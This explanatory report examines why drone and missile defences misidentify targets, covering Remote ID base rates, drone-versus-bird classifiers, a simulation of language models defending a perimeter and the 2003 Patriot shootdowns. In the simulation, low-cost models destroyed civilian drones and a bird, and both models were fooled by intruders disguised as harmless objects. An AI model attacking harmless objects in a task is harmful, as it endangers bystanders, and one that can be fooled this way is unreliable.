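The earlier formula for the share of flagged objects that are hostile is a form of Bayes' rule. For silent drones it becomes:

P(hostile | silent) = P(silent | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(silent)

The vertical bar means "given that", P(hostile) is the base rate, and P(silent) is the share of all drones that are silent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 of 10,000 drone flights over a city are hostile and that neither hostile drone broadcasts Remote ID. If 5% of the 9,998 lawful flights don't broadcast it either, that adds about 500 silent drones. Only about 0.4% of the roughly 502 silent drones the defence detects are then hostile. If it shot at all of them, it would attack about 250 harmless drones for every hostile one.

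If 50 of 100 drones over a front line are hostile and silent, and 5% of the 50 friendly ones are also silent, there are 2.5 silent friendly drones on average. About 95% of the silent drones are then hostile.

A missing Remote ID signal is equally strong evidence of hostility in both places. A hostile drone is 20 times as likely to be silent as a harmless one (100% against 5%), so silence multiplies the odds of hostility by 20. Over the city, the odds rise from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 250, so a silent drone there is still very unlikely to be hostile. On the front line, they rise from even to 20 to 1.

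The 5% is probably too low, which favours the rule. The table also includes less favourable assumptions, such as 60% silence, roughly the share of US registrations that list no Remote ID equipment. The 60% case illustrates poor compliance and is not an estimate of how many real flights are silent.

| Setting | Share of harmless drones that are silent | Average number of silent drones | Share of silent drones that are hostile |
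|---|---|---|---|
| City: 2 hostile among 10,000 | 5% | 502 | 0.4% |
| City: 2 hostile among 10,000 | 60% | 6,001 | 0.03% |
| Front line: 50 hostile among 100 | 5% | 52.5 | 95% |
| Front line: 50 hostile among 100 | 60% | 80 | 62.5% |
| Front line: 50 hostile among 100 | 100% | 100 | 50% |

Better compliance alone is unlikely to make the rule reliable over the city. For 95% of silent drones there to be hostile, no more than about one lawful flight in 95,000 could be silent. Even if every operator obeyed the law, flat batteries and poor reception would probably silence more flights than that.

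The last row matters because Remote ID is a poor choice for soldiers. It broadcasts the position of the pilot or the take-off point, which is just what the enemy wants to know. If friendly drones switch it off for that reason, all 100 drones are silent and silence carries no information at all. An army that wants the 95% result needs a secure signal that nearly all its drones carry, or reliable knowledge of where they are flying. (IFF is more secure, but it has also failed, including over the Red Sea and Kuwait.)

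Closing a zone to drones raises the base rate, as Ukraine's closure of its airspace did. But the silent share of the harmless drones left in the zone could be far higher than the 5% for drones in general, because a pilot who hasn't heard about the closure may not have heard about Remote ID either. Silence would then add little evidence of hostility beyond the drone's presence in the zone.

Remote ID can still help a defender choose which drones to inspect, since that requires much weaker evidence than firing. In the city example, operators who point their cameras only at drones that aren't broadcasting have 502 to inspect instead of 10,000, and both hostile drones are among the 502. This greatly reduces their work if hostile drones really don't broadcast, and inspecting a harmless drone takes only a few seconds of an operator's time.

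### Asking before firing

A closer look can include checking whose drone it is. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (Shoufan and Alkadi, 2021) proposes a way for a counter-drone system to do this through the traffic-management systems that aviation authorities are developing for drones. The paper argues that defences which treat every drone as an enemy will attack lawful ones that another organisation could have identified.

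The design gives the defence access to a database of registered drones and a database of authorised flights, which lists the drone, date, time and area for each flight. When the defence receives an identity, the software checks whether it is authentic, registered and up to date. It then checks whether the drone has permission for the flight and is keeping to the agreed area and time. If the drone passes every check, the defence leaves it alone and repeats the checks until the drone has gone.

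Most failures lead to one of eight "clarification protocols", in which the defence, the authority and sometimes the operator exchange messages. If no identity arrives, the software looks for an operator with permission to fly at that place and time. If it finds one, Protocol 1 begins and the authority contacts that operator:

| Operator's response | What the authority does |
|---|---|
| No answer before the deadline | Authorises the defence to stop the drone immediately |
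| "I am not flying" | Authorises the defence to stop the drone immediately |
| The drone is already transmitting, or the operator can't restore the signal | Assesses the risk, then either tolerates the flight or orders the operator to end it and lets the defence act after a delay |
| The operator has restored the signal | Asks the defence to confirm this, and assesses the risk if it can't |

The other protocols deal with identities that are missing from the register or out of date, flights without permission, and drones outside their permitted area or time. Some are lenient; for example, if a drone has permission to fly but its registration appears to have expired, the authority assumes an administrative error and lets it continue.

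Shoufan and Alkadi first modelled the design in Matlab to look for errors such as deadlocks, where the process gets stuck. They then built a networked simulation, with software standing in for the authority and the operators, and ran it on one computer with up to 250 drones at once. Clarification took about 2.5 seconds for a single drone. With 250 drones in Protocol 1, three-quarters of cases took less than 7 seconds and the slowest took 7.5.

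These results show that the software is fast enough, but not how often it would reach the right decision, because the study did not measure false positives or false negatives. The simulation also left out the time a human operator needs to answer, which could easily be the longest step. The researchers acknowledge this and add that they did not implement message security, although an intruder who injected false messages could cause fatal mistakes.

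Their own example allows 1.16 seconds for detection and classification, 2.5 for clarification and 25 for the operator to land the drone from 100 metres, nearly 29 seconds in total. In Holland Michel's example of a drone 50 seconds from a crowd, that would leave about 21 seconds for the operator to notice the message and reply, and for the defence to stop the drone if the reply was unsatisfactory. An operator may not reply in time, particularly with both hands on the controls.

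The design has the least evidence for its harshest responses. An operator who doesn't answer may have no phone signal. A reply of "I am not flying" shows only that the authority contacted the wrong person, and the drone may still belong to a hobbyist. If the software finds nobody with permission to fly there, the defence may stop a drone that isn't broadcasting Remote ID without asking anyone, depending on local policy. In much of American airspace away from airports, drone pilots don't need individual permission, so a lawful flight would leave no record. The design therefore suits an airport or another controlled zone much better than a town.

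Clarification could still remove many mistakes. If it cleared nine in ten of the 500 harmless silent drones in the city example, about 50 would remain alongside the 2 hostile ones. The hostile share would rise from 0.4% to about 4%, which is still far too low to justify firing.

### What agencies have built since

The United States now has part of the database access that Shoufan and Alkadi wanted. *Drones* (2024), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the police agencies GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. At that point, the FAA had no plan or timeline for releasing a tool to give police a broadcasting drone's registration details.

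By January 2026 the FAA had developed one, called DiSCVR, which lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, compliance and flight authorisation. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it under an agreement with the FAA, but the Department of Justice chose not to take part. At a conference in March 2026, FAA staff showed police how to access the data. Homeland Security's own Remote ID app was due in August 2025, but GAO was still waiting for an update in January 2026 and lists its recommendation as open. Work to provide live data over a network is also unfinished. In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would provide a way forward.

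DiSCVR helps an official find out who registered a drone. GAO doesn't describe any connection to a jammer or weapon, or any automatic exchange with the operator like the one in Protocol 1. The tool needs an identity to look up, so it is least useful for drones that don't broadcast one.

Shoufan and Alkadi's checks begin only after the defence has decided that an object is a drone. If the object is a gull, the software will receive no identity and may find nobody with permission to fly there. It may instead find a drone operator who has permission nearby and truthfully answers that they are not flying. Under Protocol 1, the authority would then tell the defence to stop the gull.

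## Telling drones from birds and balloons

Software can mistake a gull for a small quadcopter because the two are about the same size, fly at similar heights and speeds, and have similar radar cross-sections (a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar). Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer*, note that tethered balloons and kites also resemble drones, and that simple limits on speed or reflection don't separate such lookalikes from drones. For example, a rule to ignore anything nearly stationary would remove hovering drones as well as tethered balloons.

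### Rotors and wings

The best radar evidence comes from an object's moving parts. An approaching object slightly raises the frequency of its echo, which is the Doppler effect. Spinning blades and beating wings also move towards and away from the radar as the object flies, which adds a pattern of smaller, faster shifts called the micro-Doppler signature. According to *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar*, a bird completes about 4 wingbeats in half a second, while a drone completes at least 80 rotor cycles.

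The classifier in that analysis recognised birds about 95% of the time when the echo was 100 times as strong as the background noise, and 99% of the time when it was about 300 times as strong. It was much worse at telling three types of drone apart, getting about 63% right, compared with 33% for guessing.

Distance quickly weakens this evidence. A radar echo fades with the fourth power of distance, so an echo 300 times as strong as the noise at one kilometre is only about 20 times as strong at two. Tong and colleagues cite studies in which micro-Doppler methods were more than 90% accurate, but note that these methods generally need a high-frequency radar that dwells on the object for a long time. Many cheap surveillance radars can't do that. Some published results come from simulated echoes. For example, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested the recognition software in *AirGuard*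 on 237,600 generated images.

A balloon has neither rotors nor wings, so a good micro-Doppler reading should distinguish it from a quadcopter. But if the radar is too far away to pick up the blades, the quadcopter shows no rotor pattern. A gliding bird causes a similar problem because it isn't beating its wings. Researchers have tested methods of telling drones from birds far more than from balloons, although the object fired on near El Paso, Texas, in 2026 was a balloon.

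### Flight path, heat, shape and radio

Almost every surveillance radar records position, speed and heading, so flight paths are the easiest evidence to get. But they are ambiguous. Tong and colleagues plotted real tracks and found that birds and drones both sometimes flew straight and sometimes circled.

Infrared cameras detect heat, which helps mainly at night. A drone's motors and battery warm up in flight, but birds are warm too, and at a distance either may appear as a few bright pixels. Heat is probably more useful for finding an object than for identifying it. *EGD-YOLO* (2025), which combines infrared with ordinary video, reports that detectors not designed to account for birds can have false positive rates above 20% in cluttered scenes.

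Ordinary video shows an object's shape, which is usually enough to identify it at close range but often not at long range. Kaur, Battish and colleagues (2026) write in *YOLOBirDrone* that video systems still struggle to tell drones from birds, particularly small ones.

A radio control link is strong evidence of a drone, since birds don't transmit, though some weather balloons do. Some drones fly without a radio link, so the lack of one is only weak evidence of a bird. Dominicus points out that an operator can also control a drone over the 5G phone network, where its signals are hard to distinguish from those of other users. Motors and onboard computers give off faint stray emissions that could reveal a drone with no link, but he thinks sensors for these need time to mature.

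### The Drone-vs-Bird challenge

The Drone-vs-Bird Detection Challenge, a public competition for video software, began in 2017. *Drone vs. Bird Detection* (Coluccia, Fascista and colleagues, 2021), written by the organisers, describes the 2020 edition. Teams received 77 videos for training and 14 for testing. Their software had to draw a box around each drone in every frame and ignore the birds. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered.

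The organisers scored each entry by average precision, which is high when software finds most of the drones and few of its confident detections are wrong. A perfect score is 100%, but a score of 80% does not mean that the software mistakes 20% of birds for drones.

The winning team averaged 80.0%, but scores varied widely with conditions. The best score on a video of a fairly large, clearly visible drone was 99.9%. It was about 70% where the drone was sometimes very distant and 60% at twilight. On the three videos from moving cameras, the best scores ranged from 42% to 87%. The organisers describe the weather in the training videos as cloudy or sunny, so the competition gives little idea of how well the software would work in fog or snow.

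Detectors also did better on familiar scenery. In one team's own tests, its software scored about 94% on scenes it had trained on and 66% on unfamiliar ones, where the score varied widely depending on which videos the team held back. The official test included some locations from the training videos, so the published scores may overstate how well a detector would work at a new base. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, lists a detector with a similar gap between video collections, scoring 97% on one and 50% on Drone-vs-Bird.

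Two features of the 2020 test limit what it can show about false alarms. The organisers labelled the drones in the training videos but not the birds, and false alarms generally rose for every team when several birds appeared, including a flock in one scene. Every test video also contained a drone, whereas a camera at a real base may go for weeks without recording one.

*The Drone-vs-Bird Detection Grand Challenge at ICASSP 2023* (Coluccia, Fascista and colleagues, 2024) lists moving cameras and birds in the foreground among the conditions that entrants faced. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti, 2025) describes an entry that finished in the top three in the 2025 edition. The software examines each frame whole and then in four enlarged parts, so that distant drones appear bigger. This raised the average score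 from 55% to 74% on seven videos kept out of training. Scores for individual videos ranged from 45% to 99%. The team chose the seven partly by watching how the software performed and swapping videos in and out, so the average could be somewhat biased.

In one video of a white drone crossing a hillside, enlarging the picture lowered the score from 74% to 50% because the software began to mistake distant rocks and plants for drones. The researchers sometimes made the same mistake when they looked at the enlarged crops. A human operator who checks such an image may therefore add less protection than one would hope.

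Some camera systems have much lower error rates on a narrower task. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes cameras that watch for birds of prey near wind turbines so that the turbines can stop before a bird hits them. The classifier failed to recognise 0.7% of birds and mistook 1.1% of other objects for birds. Images of paragliders from a nearby airfield significantly increased the second figure, because a paraglider's outline can look like a bird's from some angles. A drone defence could have the same trouble with any local object that its designers didn't expect.

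### A test on military radar tracks

Tong and colleagues measured how often software mislabels a whole track, which is closer to what a defence needs. They used a military counter-drone radar and checked with a camera what each object was. Pilots flew ordinary DJI and Yuneec drones in straight lines, circles and sharp turns, or held them in a hover. The software had to label each track after only five radar readings, or 10 seconds.

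The software recognised 80% of the drones and mistook 3.15% of the birds for drones. Only 64% of the tracks it called drones were drones. These percentages imply that the test contained 40 drones and 571 birds, and that the software found 32 of the drones, missed 8 and raised 18 false alarms. With only 40 drones, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 90%.

Older methods did much worse on the same tracks, and three of them found between 25% and 38% of the drones. The training and test tracks came from the same radar, and the researchers leave testing on more varied data to future work. The result is therefore little evidence of how the newer method would perform on a different coast with different birds, or against a pilot who deliberately flies a drone like a bird.

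### Twenty false alarms a day

Suppose a radar follows 2,000 birds a day and the software mistakes 1% of them for drones. That gives 20 false drone alarms a day, or one every 72 minutes. If one real drone also appears each day and the software always recognises it, 20 of the 21 alarms are still birds. (This is Bayes' rule again, with a low base rate.)

The 3.15% error rate that Tong and colleagues measured would produce 63 false alarms. In their test, 64% of alarms were real drones, but that share was so high only because about one track in 15 was a drone. A gun that fired on the label alone would shoot at all 63 birds, which an operator with a camera could dismiss in a few minutes.

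Classification software typically gives each track a score and reports a drone when the score is high enough. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms, but the software then misses more drones. The table shows estimates of this trade-off for the radar test, assuming that the scores of birds and of drones each follow a bell curve of the same width. Only the percentages used for the second row were measured.

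| Share of birds mistaken for drones | False alarms a day from 2,000 birds | Drones missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 8 |
| 3.15% | 63 | 20 |
| 1% | 20 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 65 |

Cutting false alarms to two a day would mean missing about two-thirds of the drones. Better software or a better radar would improve every row, but someone would still have to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed drones.

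The video competition shows the same trade-off between finding drones and avoiding false alarms. In 2020, one team submitted 118,934 detections and found 87% of the 14,626 drone appearances in the test videos, while another submitted only 15,102 and found 73%. Laroca and colleagues tried adding a second program to reject false alarms. It rejected many of them, but also so many real drones that their overall results got worse.

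### Looking twice

The software could reduce false alarms by reporting a drone only after a second look confirms the first. If each look at a bird had an independent 1% chance of error, this would cut 20 false alarms a day to one every five days.

Repeated looks at the same object aren't independent, however. A gull gliding on stiff wings will probably still be gliding a second later, at nearly the same distance and in the same light, and the same software will classify it. A rock that resembles a drone may do so in every frame. If the software mistook 80% of the misidentified birds for drones again on a second look, 16 of the 20 false alarms would remain.

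Tong and colleagues gave their software up to three times as many readings, but this brought no clear improvement. With 10 readings instead of 5, it recognised 84% of the drones instead of 80%, but took 20 seconds. With 15, it recognised only 77%, and the share of birds it mistook for drones rose to 4.48%. Fewer tracks lasted long enough for the longer tests, so these differences amount to a handful of drones and may be chance.

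Watching an object for longer does help when it reveals something new, such as a wingbeat or a sharp turn. *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification* (2022) includes examples of distant birds that are hard to recognise in a single image but easier in a sequence. The wind-turbine system also became more reliable when it tracked objects from frame to frame. But a drone approaching at 15 metres per second comes 150 metres closer during 10 more seconds of watching.

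### Combining sensors

Two different kinds of sensor tend to make different mistakes, so their errors are more nearly independent than those from two looks with the same sensor. For example, a bird may resemble a drone on radar while a camera clearly shows its wings. Laroca and colleagues describe an earlier system by Svanström and others, whose cameras produced false alarms mostly from insects and clouds. Requiring two sensors to agree greatly reduced these false alarms.

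Suppose the radar in the earlier example mistakes 20 birds a day for drones. If a camera must also confirm each target before an alarm is raised, and it wrongly confirms 5% of those birds, one false alarm a day remains. But if the radar recognises 90 of 100 real drones and the camera confirms 90% of those, the defence recognises only 81. The designer could instead let either sensor raise the alarm, which would miss fewer drones but bring back the radar's 20 false alarms a day.

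These figures assume that the two sensors' errors are unrelated. In practice, a small, distant bird is hard for both to identify, and in a flock the camera may be pointing at a different bird from the one the radar reported. Fog can leave the defence with only the radar, and it must then either hold fire on everything the camera can't confirm or accept all 20 false alarms. According to Dominicus, the NATO research group concluded that no single sensor could meet every requirement, and it expected future defences to combine several. A defence that relies on a second sensor also needs a rule for what to do when that sensor can't provide confirmation.

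### Language models defending a perimeter

All the software described so far was built or trained for this one task. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, October 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could decide which objects to chase. The study simulated four drones defending a small region for 40 seconds. A defender destroys an intruder by colliding with it and is lost in the process. If it hits a bird or a civilian drone, the defender is also lost, without stopping an intruder.

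Most defenders ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model. For some tests the researchers used GPT-6.1 Sol, which its developer says performs close to its best model. In a "commander" team, one model gave orders to all four defenders. In a "consensus" team, each defender had its own model and the four divided up the targets by auction. A third kind of team had no auction, so its members often chased the same target.

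The main study used text descriptions of position and movement, without images. With the low-cost model, and leaving out the runs in which a defender sent false reports, the consensus team let intruders through 15% of the time, compared with 29% for the team without an auction and 32% for the commander team. Every object was an intruder, so these results measure teamwork and not how often a team would hit something harmless.

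The researchers then added one bird and two civilian drones to runs with four intruders, and gave the defenders' models a picture of each object along with the text. The harmless objects flew inward much as the intruders did, so movement alone would not identify them. Five teams each played five runs:

| Model | Teams | Defenders lost to birds or civilian drones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 0 of 40 |
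| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 12 of 60 |

Eleven of those 12 losses were to civilian drones and one was to a bird. In the consensus teams, the low-cost model gave up or downgraded the pursuit of a civilian drone in at most 12% of its answers. GPT-6.1 Sol achieved its clean record while still destroying intruders. Each of its two teams faced 20 intruders, and one team destroyed all of them while the other destroyed 14.

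The study never ran the mixed airspace without pictures, so it can't show how much they helped. The difference between the models is large, but five runs per team is a small sample. The pictures were also far better than a real defence is likely to get. Each was a clear 640-by-480-pixel photograph of one object, whereas most of the drones in the 2020 video competition were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The simulation paused while the models answered. GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 5.7 seconds, long enough for a real drone flying at 15 metres per second to cover about 85 metres.

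When the researchers disguised the intruders as something harmless, both models let many of them go. A one-sentence warning about possible disguises largely restored the stronger model's performance but not the weaker one's. A defence that relies on appearance can therefore miss real intruders as well as fire on harmless objects.

### When the label is right

Software that perfectly distinguished drones from birds and balloons would still not identify which drones are hostile, which is the harder problem. In the earlier example of a city with 10,000 drone flights, 2 of them hostile, the software would label all 10,000 as drones, and a weapon that fired on that label would attack the 9,998 lawful flights as well as the 2 hostile ones.

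A picture sometimes gives a clue to a drone's purpose. For example, one of the intruders in the language-model experiment was a commercial quadcopter with a grenade attached. But a drone scouting for artillery needs only the camera it came with, so in a photograph it can look exactly like one filming a wedding.

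## Patriot missiles and allied jets, Iraq 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, U.S. Army Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing all three people aboard. Both times, Patriot's software had reported an incoming missile.

The Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

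*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes an automatic mode and a semi-automatic one, in which Patriot fires only if an operator approves the shot. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot operates lower, where there is far more traffic that it could misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

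In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step of an engagement. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that batteries fired at false targets two days before the first real missile attack on their area. Soldiers had no part in those decisions, and units later switched to a manual mode.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles was tracking it. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, reports that the Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions,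 coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF signal and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

According to the Board, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds, perhaps because he counted from a later moment. FlightGlobal reported that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. The Board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the Tornado had really been a missile, waiting could have got the crew killed.

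American and British investigators stressed different causes. According to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's IFF. The British Board agreed that the IFF had failed, but five of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned Patriot and the way the U.S. Army used it.

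### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a U.S. Air Force F-16, tracking it closely as a radar does before a launch. The pilot took the radar for part of an enemy missile site and fired a missile at it. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

Pilots already feared Patriot batteries, and *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) quotes one who complained after the incident that they "were locking us up on a regular basis" and was relieved that they now had one radar fewer. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the F-16 pilot mistook a friendly unit for a hostile one because it appeared to be about to attack.

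### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look at each target.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's account, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an Iraqi missile near Karbala, and the battalion command post labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". But the second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of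 radar and software and could easily make the same mistake.

Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war, used unnamed Army sources to reconstruct what the second battery's crew saw (*Blue On Blue*, 2004). Their screen showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on their own position. They could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone did.

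Accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the launch. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the officer either didn't know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired by itself. The Washington Post reports that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command, quoted by NBC News, said that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and that soldiers broke the procedures for doing so. This fits Hawley's version, in which the officer's order removed the last safeguard and the software then fired.

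What the radar was tracking is also uncertain. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile. Hawley believes radio interference had created a false track, with no object behind it. In his account, the interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed target, found no missile there, and homed in on the F/A-18 nearby. None of these accounts gives the result of an IFF check. If Hawley is right, White's IFF could have worked perfectly and still not protected him, because the battery was not aiming at his aircraft. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which makes the question hard to settle.

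### Technical causes

The software identified anti-radar missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world, and a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The British Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Ding cites earlier research showing that tests had revealed this risk, but that nobody had fixed the problem or included it in the operators' training.

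The identification rule treated an aircraft as a threat only if its flight path was suspicious and it did not reply to IFF interrogation. An ordinary descent counted as suspicious, so the Tornado's safety depended on its IFF. The Board concluded that a valid encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement.

The coalition used two IFF codes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 signals, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment had passed a check before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Even so, the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

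The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

The battery that fired on the Tornado was also cut off from most of the information other units had. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British Board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace. The isolation may also explain the missing Mode 1 codes. Better-equipped units had a milder form of the same problem. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft could not reliably share and match their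 tracks.

False tracks were a separate fault, which Ding considers irrelevant to the Tornado shootdown. Before the invasion, Riggs had seen nonexistent missiles appear on the battalion's screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the command post shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They said afterwards that they had nearly fired on an F-18. A Patriot unit in Jordan had already seen similar tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody had warned the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

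Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, offers a possible explanation. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If two similar radars track the same aircraft, one may receive an echo of the other's pulse and process it as its own. The aircraft then seems to be at the wrong distance, with an error of

(*c* × *dt* + *dR*) / 2

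where *c* is the speed of light, *dt* is the time between the two radars' pulses, and *dR* is the difference between their distances from the aircraft. If both radars are equally far away and the second sends its pulse 100 microseconds after the first, the false target appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. If that gap changes by 7 microseconds every second, the false target seems to move at about a kilometre a second relative to the aircraft, roughly three times the speed of sound. Riggs gives that as the top speed of Iraq's missiles. The mechanism could therefore make an ordinary jet produce a track as fast as a missile's, although Postol presents it as a guess.

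### Human causes

In 2004 the Army's air defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the study that followed.

He identified automation bias, the tendency to assume the machine is right, as a main cause. The Army had encouraged this trust. It believed Patriot had performed very well in 1991, although, according to NBC News, congressional investigators later found that it had intercepted at most 4 of 47 Scuds. Patriot's organisational culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills". The British Board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that its training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

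To cancel a mistaken shot in automatic mode, an operator must notice that a track looks wrong, know what information would settle the question, find it and act on it within a minute or less. Hawley found that the Army had relied on operators to catch known classification errors but had never tested whether they could. He argues that such a system is in practice fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained.

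Hawley had a professional interest in this conclusion because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the early warning also makes his analysis more credible than one based on hindsight. A senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, since the IFF problems left them with too little time and information. He traces the accidents to how the Pentagon bought the software, because soldiers could try each design only after contractors had largely finished it, when major changes were no longer practical.

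Riggs reports two incidents that suggest operators could sometimes catch the errors. On the night White died, the other F/A-18 also appeared as a missile on the screen of a battery about 100 miles to the south. Officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time, so they examined the data and held fire. The next day, officers at the battery that had shot down White's jet saw 15 apparent missiles on their screen at once. They had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but they didn't trust the system, so they held back. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but holding fire would have been disastrous if they had been real missiles.

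### The case for Patriot

Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths.

*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, objected that Iraq's missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot didn't stop Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board accepts that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but says intercepting them was still fairly demanding because they had a short range and had to be hit high up in case they carried chemicals.

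Failing to shoot can kill more people than shooting at the wrong target. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software let a Scud through to a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 American soldiers. A simple model assumes that every missile kills 28 people if Patriot holds fire, every mistaken shot kills 2, and Patriot never misses. If *p* is the chance that a track is a real missile, holding fire kills 28*p* people on average and firing kills 2(1 − *p*). Firing therefore kills fewer people on average whenever *p* is above 1 in 15. In 2003, 9 of the 11 targets that American batteries fired on were real missiles, far above that threshold.

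This calculation overstates the case for firing, because few missiles kill 28 people. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the batteries ignored six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. The overall figure also combines ballistic missiles with supposed anti-radar missiles. All nine real missiles were ballistic, and the only target that a crew fired on as an anti-radar missile was the Tornado. The case for firing quickly is therefore much stronger for ballistic missiles than for supposed anti-radar missiles, which Iraq may hardly have used.

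Enemy missiles were also very rare compared with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. American batteries mistakenly fired on two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties, but these mistakes made up 18% of the batteries' engagements. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft.

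### Changes after 2003

After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries launched nothing more during the war, but there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, so this doesn't show that the restriction was safe. Hawley notes that a missile could have arrived before the Air Force gave permission to fire. The Air Force still controlled Patriot's authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

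The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British Board's findings, recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning in the Tornado for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4 and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. The U.S. Army (2004) listed satellite radio links for battalion command posts among its improvements. These measures address causes of the Tornado's loss, but IFF failures continued and contributed to later incidents over the Red Sea and Kuwait.

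The Army also added a setting called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement, without the drawbacks of keeping launchers on standby. This should prevent another accidental launch like the one he describes in the F/A-18 case, but it might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew in that case chose to fire.

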